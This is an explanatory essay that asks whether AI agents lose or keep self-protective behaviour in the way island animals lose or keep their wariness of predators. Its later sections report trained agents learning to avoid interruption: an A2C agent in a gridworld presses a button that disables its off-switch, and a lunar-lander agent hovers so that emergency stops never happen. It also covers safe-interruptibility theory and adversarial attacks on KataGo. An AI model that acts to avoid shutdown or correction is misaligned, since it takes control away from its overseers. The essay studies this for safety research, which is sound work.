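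At first, the melomys living with quolls were wary of unfamiliar things in general. Over the next two years they began to avoid seeds that smelled of quoll, although they stayed warier of new things than melomys in quoll-free areas. Their wariness meant that each animal took fewer seeds. The researchers can't tell how much of the change came from individuals adjusting and how much from quolls killing the bold ones. The order of events fits learning well, since a frightened animal might avoid everything new until it works out what is dangerous. But survival was falling at the same time, so selection could have contributed from the beginning.

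Some Galápagos lava lizards flee sooner on islands where people introduced cats than on islands without cats, so feral cats may have made these lizards warier too. But no one measured the lizards' wariness before the cats arrived for this comparison, and some of the difference could be older. The comparison also doesn't show when any wariness returned, or whether lizards learned to flee sooner or the slow-reacting ones died.

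A more controlled experiment used the burrowing bettong, another small relative of the kangaroos. By the 1990s wild bettongs survived only on three islands, where they had probably lived without mammalian predators for at least 6,000 years. Foxes and cats had wiped them out on the mainland, and every attempt to bring them back outside a fence has failed. In 2014 researchers at Arid Recovery, a fenced reserve in the South Australian desert, picked 352 bettongs at random from a predator-free paddock and moved them into one where they gradually added feral cats. They then trapped and shot cats to keep the danger low. Because the selection was random, the bettongs they moved should not have been warier than the rest to begin with.

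Within a few years the two groups behaved differently. The British Ecological Society's *Know your enemy* describes the bettongs that lived with cats as harder to approach, more inclined to hide in traps and increasingly wary while feeding. Crowding or vegetation might also have differed between the paddocks, so in 2020 the researchers moved 11 bettongs from each group into a shared pen without cats and tested them over the following months.

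The results were mixed, and 21 of 27 comparisons showed no difference between the groups. Bettongs that had lived with cats looked up more often when feeding beside cat urine, and they gave fewer alarm calls, which can give away an animal's position. Only the bettongs that had not lived with cats grew calmer in traps over the months. But in an unfamiliar enclosure, the cat-exposed animals spent less time under cover, the opposite of the researchers' prediction, and neither group clearly distinguished a stuffed cat from a stuffed rabbit.

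Chance would produce one or two differences in a set of 27, so six are probably not all flukes. They suggest that some wariness lasted for up to seven months after the bettongs left the cats. The shared pen did not establish whether this wariness was learned, because the researchers moved animals that had already lived with cats instead of comparing young raised in identical conditions. Selection is also possible, because the cats had been killing bettongs and limiting their numbers. Bettongs in the cat paddock came to have longer hind feet, which hints at selection because foot length isn't learned. In an earlier release, bettongs with experience of cats survived among predators no better than those without it, so exposure to cats may do little to improve survival.

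### When wariness does not return

Some populations have lived beside new predators for a long time without learning to recognise them. Balearic lizards, the species that flees early on Rei and late on Aire, disappeared from the main island of Menorca after people introduced predators. *From tameness to wariness* tested three surviving populations that live with different levels of predation. None reacted differently to the scent of snakes than to an odourless control.

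The Balearic lizards may have lost the ability to recognise snakes, but the researchers point out that they may never have had it. An introduced species, the Italian wall lizard, responded to one of Menorca's snakes by moving slowly and waving its tail. Another introduced lizard did not, even though two kinds of snake live throughout its range on the island. Living with a predator evidently does not guarantee that a population will come to recognise it.

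Tasmanian bandicoots have been exposed to cats and dogs for about 200 years, and *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs* concludes that this has not been long enough for them to recognise the danger. Mainland bandicoots, whose ancestors lived alongside dingoes for some 4,000 years, do respond to dogs. The melomys changed much faster, within two years, possibly because hunting by a newly released population of quolls affects prey much more strongly than occasional encounters with domestic dogs. The researchers expect the time to differ for each pair of predator and prey.

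*Training fails to elicit behavioral change in a marsupial* (Jolly, Webb and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to teach wariness directly to captive-born quolls of Astell descent. The researchers repeatedly brought a live dingo or domestic dog near the quolls and gave them a shock through the cage floor if they foraged while it was there. Before and after the training, they measured how much dingo-scented food the quolls left uneaten, since a nervous animal stops eating sooner. The training made no discernible difference.

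The researchers suggest that their method may have been too weak, because ethics limited how much they could frighten the animals, or that quolls that no longer recognise a predator may be very hard to teach in captivity. The quolls might also have learned to fear the sight of a dingo without showing it in the test. During training, they received shocks in the presence of a live animal they could see, hear and smell, but the test used scent alone.

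Astell quolls can learn to avoid some things, as their successful training with cane toads showed. Other marsupials can learn about predators too. Griffin, Evans and Blumstein (2002) describe an experiment in which tammar wallabies saw a stuffed fox while a person acted out an attempt to capture them. Afterwards the wallabies reacted more strongly to the fox and to a model cat, but not to a young goat of about the same size, so they had not simply become nervous of every unfamiliar animal. They seem to have been predisposed to treat predators as a group, and one bad experience with a fox was enough to trigger this response. The Astell quolls may have lost that predisposition for dingoes, in which case the shocks could not have revived it.

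### Havens that keep some predators

Because lost wariness can be hard to restore, conservationists are looking for ways to prevent the loss. *Sustained predation pressure may prevent the loss of anti‐predator traits* (Harrison, Phillips and colleagues, 2024) compared woylies in two havens, one free of all mammalian predators and the other containing chuditch, native carnivores closely related to the northern quoll. The researchers paired each haven with a population outside, where woylies faced both chuditch and introduced predators. They suggest that low but constant predation may be enough to keep a haven population wary. The evidence is tentative because there was only one haven of each kind, and the two could have differed in many ways besides the presence of chuditch.

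Low-level predation would prevent the loss of wariness, and the comparison does not show how quickly woylies would regain wariness once they had lost it. If low-level predation does maintain wariness, this complicates the inference to AI, because even a few foreseeable and avoidable interruptions might be enough to maintain self-protection in a training regime that its developers regard as practically threat-free.

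A haven for quenda, a kind of bandicoot, gives the idea some support. Its quenda still encounter a few predators and breed a little with the population outside. Harrison, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Predator exposure and gene flow as tools to preserve antipredator traits*, found little difference between the quenda inside and outside the haven. Both groups ate less at feeding stations that smelled of fox and were equally vigilant there. If anything, the quenda inside struggled more when people handled them, the reverse of the pattern in woylies. The researchers found no sign that food was scarcer inside, so these quenda may also have had little to gain from giving up their caution. The researchers do not yet know whether the occasional predators or the wary mates from outside did more to preserve that caution.

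## Why do some defences vanish in a few generations and others last for thousands?

Northern quolls on Astell Island lost their fear of dingoes within about 13 generations, yet ground squirrels around Lake Tahoe still throw sand at rattlesnakes after some 70,000 years without them. Both populations had lost a predator, so that loss alone can't explain why one defence vanished and the other lasted.

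Lahti and colleagues draw a curve relating the strength of a trait, such as how readily an animal flees, to the number of young the animal leaves. Where there are predators, the curve peaks at some level of wariness. If the curve flattens once the predators are gone, bold and wary animals do equally well, so only mutation and chance can erode the defence, and the loss should be slow. If the peak moves towards boldness instead, wariness has become a handicap and should disappear quickly. If wariness depends on genes that the animal needs for something else, the peak may barely move, and the defence can last as long as that other need does.

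Lahti and colleagues concede that nobody can yet test these predictions properly in the wild, because biologists have rarely measured how much an unused trait reduces fitness. But a calculation with hypothetical numbers shows which mechanisms are fast enough to explain a given loss.

### Mutation and drift

Every generation, copying errors damage a few genes. While predators are about, an animal that inherits a broken defence is more likely to be eaten before it breeds. Without predators, it passes the broken gene on like any other. Suppose that a defence depends on one gene, that a fraction u of the working copies break in each generation, and that the breakage has no effect on how many young an animal raises. After t generations, the share of copies that still work is:

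working share = (1 − u)ᵗ

If u is 0.00001, or one copy in a hundred thousand, half the copies will have failed after about 69,000 generations. After 13 generations, 99.99% will still work. Most behaviors depend on many genes, which speeds up the decay. If damage to any one of a hundred genes would ruin the defence, the half-life drops to about 690 generations. Even then, nearly 99% of the population would still have the defence after 13 generations.

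Lahti and colleagues found only two field measurements of this process, both concerning sexual reproduction in plants. Trembling aspens can spread by cloning, so a clone can persist without good pollen. A comparison of clones of different ages suggested that their fertility falls by 0.01% to 0.1% a year. In wild radish, nine generations of mutations made the plants more variable but did not significantly lower the average.

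Luck matters too, because some animals leave more young than others for reasons that have nothing to do with their genes. Biologists call the resulting changes drift. If a fraction p of the gene copies are broken and N animals breed, that fraction typically moves in one generation by about:

√(p(1 − p) / 2N)

When half the copies of a gene are broken, drift typically changes that share by five percentage points per generation among 50 breeding animals, and by half a point among 5,000. Drift could therefore remove a defence from a small island population within a hundred generations or so. But it has no preferred direction, and from an even split it is as likely to restore the defence as to remove it. It is therefore a poor explanation when many populations change in the same way, or when a population is as large as the one on Astell soon became.

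### What a defence costs

Selection can work much faster. Suppose that animals with a one-gene defence leave only 1 − s times as many young as animals without it, where s is the cost. The ratio of defended to undefended animals then shrinks by that factor every generation. For the defence to fall from 99% of the population to 1%, the ratio has to go from 99:1 to 1:99, a 9,801-fold drop. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2, so:

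generations needed = 9.2 / (−ln(1 − s))

If the defence lowers fitness by 1%, the formula gives about 914 generations for its loss, compared with about 179 at 5% and 13 at 50%. The formula applies to animals with one copy of the gene. Mammals have two, and if an animal loses the defence only when both copies are broken, the broken version spreads far more slowly at first, because nearly all the animals carrying it still have the defence.

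Some drawbacks of a defence apply wherever the animal lives, such as the energy needed to make a defensive chemical, while others depend on the surroundings. Threespine sticklebacks are small fish with bony plates along their sides. Making the plates slows their growth in fresh water but not in the sea, possibly because fresh water contains less of the minerals the plates require. Populations that moved into lakes with fewer predatory fish have often lost much of this armour. A defence can also make it harder to attract mates. Blumstein (2009) notes that male guppies soon lose their camouflage where predators have gone, because females prefer bright males.

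The disadvantages of a defence can also shrink over time. In one New England population of potato beetles, one of the disadvantages of insecticide resistance shrank between 1999 and 2005, apparently because other genes had changed to compensate. Lahti and colleagues therefore think it plausible that older defences have smaller disadvantages than new ones, which would help them last.

Even a very fast loss may have causes besides selection. Worms at one polluted site lost most of their resistance to the metal cadmium within 9 to 18 generations of a clean-up. But the clean-up also shrank the worm population, and many non-resistant worms probably moved in from outside.

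The one-gene formula can match the quolls' 13 generations, but only if cautious quolls raised half as many young as bold ones. It is easier to explain the change if wariness depends on many genes, each with a small effect. Animal breeders predict changes in such traits with a simple equation:

R = h² × S

R is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. S, the measure of selection, is the difference between the average of the animals that breed and the average of the whole population. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation between animals that comes from genetic differences that parents reliably pass on.

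Suppose the wariest fifth of the animals fail to breed in each generation. If wariness follows a bell curve, the breeders will be about 0.35 standard deviations less wary than the whole population. With a heritability of 0.3, average wariness falls by 0.3 × 0.35, or about 0.1 standard deviations, per generation. After 13 generations it has fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations, and the average animal is bolder than roughly 91% of the original population. A one-gene defence that reduced its carriers' number of offspring by a fifth would need about 41 generations to go from 99% to 1%. Half of that time would pass before it fell to 50%, because animals without the defence are so rare at first. A trait influenced by many genes changes sooner because the population has plenty of fairly bold animals from the start.

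This calculation assumes that heritability and selection stay constant. In practice, genetic variation tends to decline, which slows the change. A shift of 1.4 standard deviations also would not remove every wary animal, although it could easily look like a complete loss in a small experiment.

### Crowding makes caution expensive

Jolly and Phillips (2021), in *Rapid evolution in predator-free conservation havens*, argue that caution put the Astell quolls at a serious disadvantage because they had to compete with each other. With no predators to hold their numbers down, the quolls had outgrown their food supply within four years. Competition from other quolls was then the main threat to a quoll's breeding success, and one that stayed hidden or hesitated over unfamiliar food would lose out to one that did not. On this view, a crowded haven selects against caution as well as relaxing selection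 for it.

The trade-off between caution and competitive ability is a hypothesis, which leaves a gap in the argument. Jolly and Phillips infer strong selection mainly from the speed of the loss. Some evidence from fenced reserves is consistent with their view. In *Perverse outcomes from fencing fauna*, the fenced woylies became lighter as well as calmer, as expected if food was short. The fenced quenda showed no sign of a food shortage and stayed wary.

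Jolly and Phillips suggest keeping some predators in havens, culling crowded populations, or giving the animals extra food. Extra food would also test whether competition drives the loss. If it does, well-fed populations should stay wary for longer than hungry ones, even though both live without predators.

If they are right, a defence should decay quickly in the absence of threats only if something in the new surroundings penalises it. Competing with hungry neighbours for food can make quolls bold, but the absence of dingoes alone doesn't. The second step of the inference about AI leaves out this penalty, which is the most important part.

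### Genes with several jobs

Many genes affect more than one trait, which biologists call pleiotropy. A useless trait can therefore survive because its genes also do something useful, or vanish because they interfere with something useful. In Mexican cavefish, for example, stronger activity in one genetic signalling pathway produces more taste buds but also kills cells in the developing lens of the eye, so selection for a better sense of taste in the dark may have helped to make the fish blind.

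LeBas, Rodger and colleagues (2024), in *The best of both worlds*, propose that fear has a similar link to fertility. They think fearful mammals tend to produce fewer young for genetic reasons, so a haven could lose its wary animals because calm ones breed faster, even without competition for food.

Their best evidence is a 20-year experiment with merino sheep. Researchers bred one line for calmness and another for nervousness, selecting only on how agitated each animal was. The nervous ewes came to ovulate less and had fewer multiple pregnancies. Their lambs stood up sooner after birth and tried harder to escape, which would be useful around predators. Selecting for reproduction instead of temperament gave a matching result. Flocks that farmers had bred for twins and lamb survival stayed closer to a threatening human than unselected flocks did.

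LeBas and colleagues suspect that brain chemicals such as serotonin connect the two traits. Foxes and mink bred for tameness have different serotonin levels from other foxes and mink and come into breeding condition at different times. The chemistry is plausible, but nearly all of this evidence comes from farmed animals. LeBas and colleagues cite an analysis of many species, which found that bolder animals bred more successfully in captivity but not in the wild. They presume that predators cancel out the advantage in the wild. That would fit their proposal, but the advantage might instead exist only under farm conditions. A much more direct test would be to look in haven populations for changes in the genes that differ between calm and nervous sheep, as they suggest.

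A defence can also last because it is linked to other traits that are still useful. Lahti and colleagues call this buttressing pleiotropy and expect it to be common in behavior, because fleeing, feeding and mating all use the same senses, nerves and hormones. They add that no one has demonstrated the effect directly in a natural population.

A parasitic fly in Hawaii finds male crickets by their song, and on several islands males have lost the wing structures that make the sound. Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey (2022), in *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*, report that the silent males still move their wings as if singing, and that in some populations their effort has not declined after about 50 generations. The movement uses energy and produces no song, so selection ought to oppose it. But the nerve circuits behind it also serve other behaviors, and a mutation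 that stopped the movement would probably harm those too.

### Behavior often outlasts the body

The crickets fit a wider pattern. Rayner and colleagues found many cases in which animals kept a behavior after it had stopped being useful, often while a related part of the body shrank or disappeared. These are some of the defences they list:

| Animal | Defence | Time without the predator | Outcome |
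|---|---|---|---|
| Impala, wildebeest and warthogs | Reacting to lion calls | Up to about 20 generations | Similar to populations living with lions |
| Trinidadian guppies | Swimming in schools | 16 years, or about 50 generations | Schooling unchanged, males brighter |
| Baltic clams | Burrowing to escape crabs | Several thousand years | Similar to clams living with crabs |
| Threespine sticklebacks | Various responses to predators | Up to 20,000 years, under reduced predation | Behavior little reduced, armour much reduced |
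| California ground squirrels | Responses to snakes | 70,000 to 300,000 years | All responses persist to some degree, venom resistance reduced |

Some defences last longer than others partly because armour burdens an animal every day, while fleeing burdens it only when it flees. If nothing triggers an escape response, wary and bold animals do equally well. The selection differential (S) in the breeder's equation is then zero, so average wariness doesn't change, however heritable it is. Behavior also tends to be less heritable than body form, because experience and circumstances affect it so much, and this slows any change that selection does cause.

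The pattern may be weaker than the list suggests. Rayner and colleagues say that nobody has tested it statistically across species, and a useless behavior that persists attracts more attention from biologists than one that disappeared. Some entries also depend on how long researchers waited. In another population of guppies, defensive behavior did decline after about 100 generations.

The ground squirrels have had much longer to change. The psychologist Richard Coss compared populations that had lived without rattlesnakes for different lengths of time. The squirrels around Lake Tahoe have lost almost all their resistance to venom. Yet according to Rayner and colleagues, squirrels in some snake-free places are cautious even around sticks that look a little like snakes. Lahti and colleagues contrast them with Arctic ground squirrels, which have lived without snakes for an estimated three million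 years. The Arctic squirrels inspect a rattlesnake in a relaxed posture, show no sign of recognising it as a predator, and have no resistance to its venom.

If a squirrel generation takes a year, 70,000 years is about one half-life in the single-gene calculation above, and three million years is more than 40. Slow decay by mutation could therefore explain both results if the defence needed only one gene. But recognising a snake and throwing sand at it must take many genes. With a hundred of them, the defence should have disappeared within several thousand years, so something has probably been maintaining it around Lake Tahoe.

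The evidence from pronghorn, the North American antelope, is more disputed. John Byers argued in 1997 that they run so fast because their ancestors had to escape fast predators that died out in the Pleistocene, which ended about 11,700 years ago. Rayner and colleagues call the claim controversial. Other mammals still kill some pronghorn, and golden eagles presumably do too, so speed may never have stopped being useful.

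Galápagos finches kept their wariness over a much shorter period. The zoologist Kiyoko Gotanda walked towards small ground finches on islands that had never had introduced predators, on islands that still had cats and rats, and on islands where conservationists had removed them 8 and 13 years earlier. The University of Cambridge reports that finches on the cleared islands were as ready to flee as those still living with predators, and that both flew off much sooner than finches on the untouched islands. Most of the birds on the cleared islands had probably never lived with the predators, so later generations must have acquired the wariness. Gotanda doesn't know whether they inherited it or learned it from older birds.

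The quolls lost their fear of dingoes in roughly thirteen years, but the finches were still cautious after that long. Gotanda points out that every needless flight uses time and energy that a bird could have spent on feeding or breeding. The finches may lose less through their caution than the quolls did, or they may need longer to change, since a wasteful habit can persist for several generations before selection has much effect.

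### One predator may stand in for another

Few animals have only one predator, which suggests another reason for defences to last. The multipredator hypothesis is that one remaining predator can maintain defences against predators that have gone. Blumstein (2006), in *The Multipredator Hypothesis and the Evolutionary Persistence of Antipredator Behavior*, bases it on two assumptions. One is pleiotropy, since becoming alarmed and looking around are useful against almost any predator. The other is linkage, meaning that genes for different defences lie close together on a chromosome, so young tend to inherit them together.

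This argument relies mainly on pleiotropy. If eagles kill animals that can't become alarmed, they also preserve the part of the snake defence that depends on alarm. Linkage gives weaker protection, because a mutation can break a gene for recognising snakes and leave the neighbouring gene intact. Eagles would be no more likely to catch an animal with that mutation. Blumstein predicts that geneticists will find defence genes in clusters, but he acknowledged in 2006 that precise genetic evidence was lacking.

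He also limits the hypothesis to defences that place a similar burden on the animal. An animal that freezes at a harmless shadow loses a few minutes of feeding, but a stickleback's armour uses resources that could have gone into reproduction. Sticklebacks quickly lose their armour when predatory fish disappear, and he does not expect such burdensome defences to become part of the package. In a simulation he made with colleagues, how much an animal lost by escaping also mattered more than the presence of predators.

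In *A Test of the Multi-Predator Hypothesis*, Blumstein, Daniel and Springett (2004) tested the idea on tammar wallabies. They filmed tammars feeding at night in four places. Tutanning, a reserve in Western Australia, had predatory mammals, birds and reptiles. Garden Island had birds and reptiles, and Kangaroo Island had only birds. In Rotorua, New Zealand, tammars had lived with practically no predators since people brought their ancestors from Australia about 130 years earlier.

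In all three places with predators, tammars in larger groups spent less time looking around and more time feeding. Those in New Zealand did not adjust to group size. The Kangaroo Island result is the most interesting, because feeding in a group helps against predatory mammals, and the island's tammars had lived without them for 9,500 years. The eagles there hunt by day, when the wallabies are alone in thick cover, so feeding in a group at night can't do much against them.

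The researchers then caught 15 tammars on Kawau, the New Zealand island from which the Rotorua population came. While each animal ate grated carrot, a stuffed cat, a stuffed fox or a foam thylacine (an extinct, wolf-like marsupial) slid out from behind a curtain. For comparison, the researchers also used a stuffed wallaby, an empty cart and nothing. The thylacine disturbed the tammars most, and they showed little sign of recognising the cat as a predator. Blumstein and colleagues think the tammars were mainly reacting to size, since the thylacine was the largest model and the cat the smallest animal. In an earlier experiment, tammars from Kangaroo Island had recognised both the fox and the cat.

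These results fit the hypothesis well, but only one of the four populations had no predators, and New Zealand differs from the Australian sites in other ways. Hunters and poisoned bait had also recently reduced the Rotorua wallaby population. A direct test of whether the effect of group size differed between the four places fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052 for feeding and 0.058 for looking).

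It is also uncertain how the eagles might maintain the wallabies' defences. They may preserve the genes for recognising predators by killing wallabies that lack them, or their attacks may keep each wallaby generally fearful, so that it reacts to other dangers as well. Blumstein and colleagues mention an experiment in which squirrel monkeys that had never met a snake feared snakes only if they had grown up eating live insects. Raising Kangaroo Island tammars away from eagles would help to distinguish between these explanations.

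The western grey kangaroos of Kangaroo Island are a useful comparison because they share the island with the tammars. Blumstein counts them as isolated from all predators for about 9,500 years, presumably because they are too large for eagles. They no longer adjust their vigilance to group size. But they are a different species, and the adjustment may never have been as important to them.

Mollies living in springs rich in toxic sulphide give the hypothesis further support. They meet few predatory fish there, but birds and invertebrates hunt them, so they have never been free of predators. *Predator Avoidance in Extremophile Fish* found that these mollies still avoid predatory cichlids from ordinary waters, even when they have never met one. However, they also avoid harmless cichlids, so they may be responding partly to the general appearance of the family.

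Another possibility is that animals respond to a missing predator because it resembles one they still meet. *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté* calls this the predator archetype hypothesis. It would explain why an animal that lives with one kind of cat fears another, but it does not easily explain how eagles could preserve a wallaby's fear of foxes. On this point, the evidence from the Kangaroo Island tammars fits the multipredator hypothesis better.

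*Has an invasive lizard lost its antipredator behaviours following 40 generations* (Naimo, Jones and colleagues, 2021) compared delicate skinks introduced to Lord Howe Island, which had lived without snakes for 40 generations, with skinks from the mainland population they came from. Huntsman spiders prey on both populations. The two groups responded in the same way to predator scents, as the hypothesis predicts. But neither group avoided shelters that smelled of snake when the researchers simulated a bird attack. The mainland skinks don't seem to have this defence, so the similarity is weak evidence that the island skinks kept it.

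Other evidence counts against the hypothesis. Quokkas, small relatives of the wallabies, had been isolated from predators for 7,000 years and still adjusted their behavior to group size, whereas the New Zealand tammars had lost that adjustment in 130 years. When Blumstein and Daniel compared more species in 2005, living on an island seemed to affect this adjustment more than predators did. Blumstein accepts that calm founding animals or the different demands of island life could be responsible.

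Evidence from lizards also fits poorly with the idea that any one predator is enough to maintain the whole defence. The Balearic lizards ignore the scent of snakes even though they live with other predators, but they may never have recognised it. In the Aegean, wall lizards that lived with more kinds of predator fled from farther away, although on this idea the extra kinds should have added little.

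The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because almost every habitat contains something that eats the animal. *Overcoming the phantoms of the past* discusses pitvipers on Brazilian islands that still defend themselves after 11,000 years apart from the mainland. It suggests that some predator still threatens them or that too little time has passed, and it also considers whether the defences are too small a burden to disappear. Researchers can rule out the first explanation only in places without any predators, and they have studied very few of these.

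## What does the comparison predict, and do simple trained agents bear it out?

A programmer can make a place without predators by leaving interruptions out of a simulated world, so small trained agents offer a cleaner test of the island inference than most animals do. To apply the biology to them, each biological term needs a counterpart in training:

| Biology | Training | How well they match |
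|---|---|---|
| Predator | Interruption | Weak: a predator ends a life, but an interruption only ends an episode |
| Fitness | Reward | Fair: both determine what becomes more common, but reward need not depend on survival |
| Cost of vigilance | Cost of avoiding interruption | Good: both use up time or effort |
| Generation | Training update | Weak: a generation replaces many animals, but an update adjusts one network |

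An interruption acts like a predator only to the extent that it lowers the agent's reward. A developer could cancel that loss by giving the agent reward for the part of the task it missed, which has no equivalent for an animal that a predator has killed.

A generation corresponds even less closely to an update. A population contains wary and bold animals at the same time, and predators remove some of them. Training usually adjusts a single network, whose actions vary in the same situation because it chooses them partly at random. Each update also moves the weights in a calculated direction, whereas mutations are random. The 13 generations in which the Astell quolls lost their fear therefore don't translate into any particular number of updates.

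### When avoidance pays

Suppose that a task earns a reward R, and that with probability q someone interrupts the agent and it earns nothing. The agent can take a precaution that always works but lowers its reward by c. Without the precaution it earns (1 − q)R on average, and with it R − c. The difference is:

gain from avoidance = (R − c) − (1 − q)R = qR − c

If R is 1, c is 0.01 and q is 0.05, avoidance gains 0.04 per episode. If interruptions never happen, avoidance loses 0.01 per episode. It breaks even at q = c/R, which here is one interruption in a hundred episodes. If q and c are both zero, the reward creates no pressure for or against avoidance.

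When q is zero and c is not, training selects against the precaution, as competition for food may have selected against caution on Astell Island. A little predation may be enough to keep a population wary, and the formula gives the equivalent threshold for a trained agent. If a precaution reduces the task's reward by a thousandth, it is worthwhile when it prevents slightly more than one interruption per thousand episodes.

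The speed of the change depends on how often the agent tries the precaution. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, suppose that a single adjustable number z sets the probability p of taking it, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With η as the step size, the average gradient step is then:

change in z = η × p(1 − p) × (qR − c)

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the agent takes the precaution half the time. It is almost zero when the agent nearly always or nearly never does, so an agent that never tries a precaution never learns that it raises reward. A precaution that lowers reward also fades slowly once it is rare. In the one-gene model of a defence that lowers fitness, the fall from 1% of the population to 0.1% takes about a quarter as long as the fall from 99% to 1%. When the agent's probability of taking the precaution falls over the same ranges, the 1% to 0.1% stage takes about four times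 as long as the 99% to 1% stage. Practical algorithms rescale their steps, so the ratio will differ, but a rare habit that slightly lowers reward could survive a lot of training.

The comparison leads to these predictions:

- An agent that never meets an avoidable interruption in training does not learn to avoid one.
- Once interruptions stop, further training removes any avoidance that costs reward.
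- Training against one kind of threat may sustain defences against others.

The prediction about other threats is the most speculative, because it comes from the multipredator hypothesis and not from the formula.

The predictions all concern what reward teaches, so they leave open what an agent does in situations its training never covered. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that produces the best performance in training. They construct a new situation in which most of those functions would not favor shutdown. The assumption is doubtful, since training probably finds some solutions much more easily than others. But their argument makes clear that training an agent without pressure to avoid shutdown is not the same as training it to accept shutdown.

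### An off-switch in a small world

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of simulated worlds on small grids. In one, an agent has to cross a warehouse to reach a goal. Its direct route passes through a narrow corridor with a square that interrupts the agent half the time, holding it there until the episode ends. A button elsewhere disables the interruption. The researchers wanted the agent to take the direct route and ignore the button.

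The agent loses a point for every step and gains 50 at the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the task, gives totals of 42 points for an uninterrupted direct trip of 8 steps and 38 for a 12-step trip by way of the button. An interrupted agent ends with −100, so interruption lowers the direct trip's score by 142 points, while the detour lowers it by 4. With a 0.5 chance of interruption, pressing the button raises the expected score by 0.5 × 142 − 4 = 67 points. It would still raise the expected score if the chance were only about 3%.

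Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms that were standard at the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. In the same environment and with the same rewards, A2C learned to press the button, but the interruptions did not affect what Rainbow learned.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) provides the theory behind this difference. In its example, a robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns about 0.5 on average, and a robot that learns from this average will stay indoors. In the formula, R is 1, q is 0.5 and c is 0.4, so avoidance gains 0.1. Staying indoors counts as self-protection because it makes shutdown less likely, even though the robot has not disabled anything. An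 animal that gives up a rich feeding ground because predators hunt there does much the same.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions during training have no lasting effect on what it learns. In the long run it must act as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. They compare two simple learning rules, both of which keep a running estimate, Q(s, a), of the future reward from taking action a in situation s:

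Q-learning: new Q(s, a) = (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ × the highest Q in the next situation]

Sarsa: new Q(s, a) = (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ × the Q of the next action actually taken]

Here r is the immediate reward, α sets how fast the estimate changes, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a supervisor forces the agent to take an action that earns little in the next situation. Sarsa counts the forced action, so it lowers its estimate of the step that led there. Q-learning counts the best action available, even if the agent couldn't take it, so its estimate of that step does not fall.

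Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible as long as the agent still explores enough. Sarsa is not, but a small change makes it so. During an interruption, the modified update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced action. Rainbow extends Q-learning, while A2C, like Sarsa, learns from the results of the actions it actually takes.

Even Rainbow's indifference depended on which action the program recorded. When the agent tries to move left out of the interruption square, the interruption makes it move up instead, which keeps it on the same square. Leike and colleagues had to alter their program to record this move as "up". If it had recorded "left", the network would have learned that moving left often leads nowhere and would have assigned the corridor a lower value.

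The gridworld therefore supports the claim that threats produce avoidance, but only for some learning rules. Natural selection has no such exception, because a dead animal leaves no more young, however anyone records its death. The experiment also lacks a version without interruptions, so it can't confirm that A2C would have ignored the button in their absence. The task is still in use, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes it among tests for language models.

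### How far safe interruptibility reaches

The proofs cover interruptions in which someone temporarily controls the agent's actions. If an interruption instead ends the episode, no further reward follows, and Q-learning will lower the estimated value of the actions that led to it. A Q-learning agent could then learn to press a button that prevents the interruption, just as A2C did.

Orseau and Armstrong also extend a weaker form of their result to an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. They offer this result as a counterexample to Omohundro and Bostrom's concern that a superintelligent agent might resist shutdown. It shows that great ability need not lead to resistance. But it depends on a learning procedure designed to prevent resistance, so it is weak evidence about agents that developers train in the usual ways.

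They leave open whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible. These methods directly adjust how an agent chooses actions, and they include A2C and most of the reinforcement learning used on language models. They also leave open how to handle interruptions on a known schedule, such as a shutdown every night at two. The agent should prepare for these interruptions, perhaps by putting down what it is carrying, but should not resist them.

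*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) describes an attempt to apply the idea to a policy-search method for drone navigation. A supervisor sometimes takes the controls during training, and the program leaves out those steps when it updates the part of the network that chooses actions. This may not make the drone indifferent to overrides. Orseau and Armstrong warn that changing the training examples can introduce its own bias, and the drone's earlier choices can still affect whether a supervisor takes over.

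*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes agents trained with simulated emergency stops, including one that steers a lunar lander. In one version, a simulated supervisor stopped the craft if it descended too quickly near the ground. An existing training method penalized the agent for each stop and gave it no other reward. The agent learned to avoid stops by staying away from the ground, so it never landed. When the researchers combined the penalty with a rough flying policy that had already been trained, the agent learned to land.

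This shows how the reward an agent gives up by avoiding stops affects the form avoidance takes. The hovering agent got no reward for landing, so it lost nothing by hovering. Anyone who looked only for tampering with the stop signal would have missed this avoidance. The result does not test whether avoidance arises as a by-product of some other task, because the agent was rewarded only for avoiding stops.

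### Attacks that Go programs had never met

The best-known evidence on agents that have never met a threat comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself, so it faced only attacks that arose in those games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) expected this self-play to have "immunized" KataGo against any weakness that is easy to find, so they looked for weaknesses that are harder to find.

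Researchers trained a program, the adversary, purely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The adversary won 97% of its games when KataGo was playing far better than any human, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Yet the adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. In the games KataGo lost, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it to beat a KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

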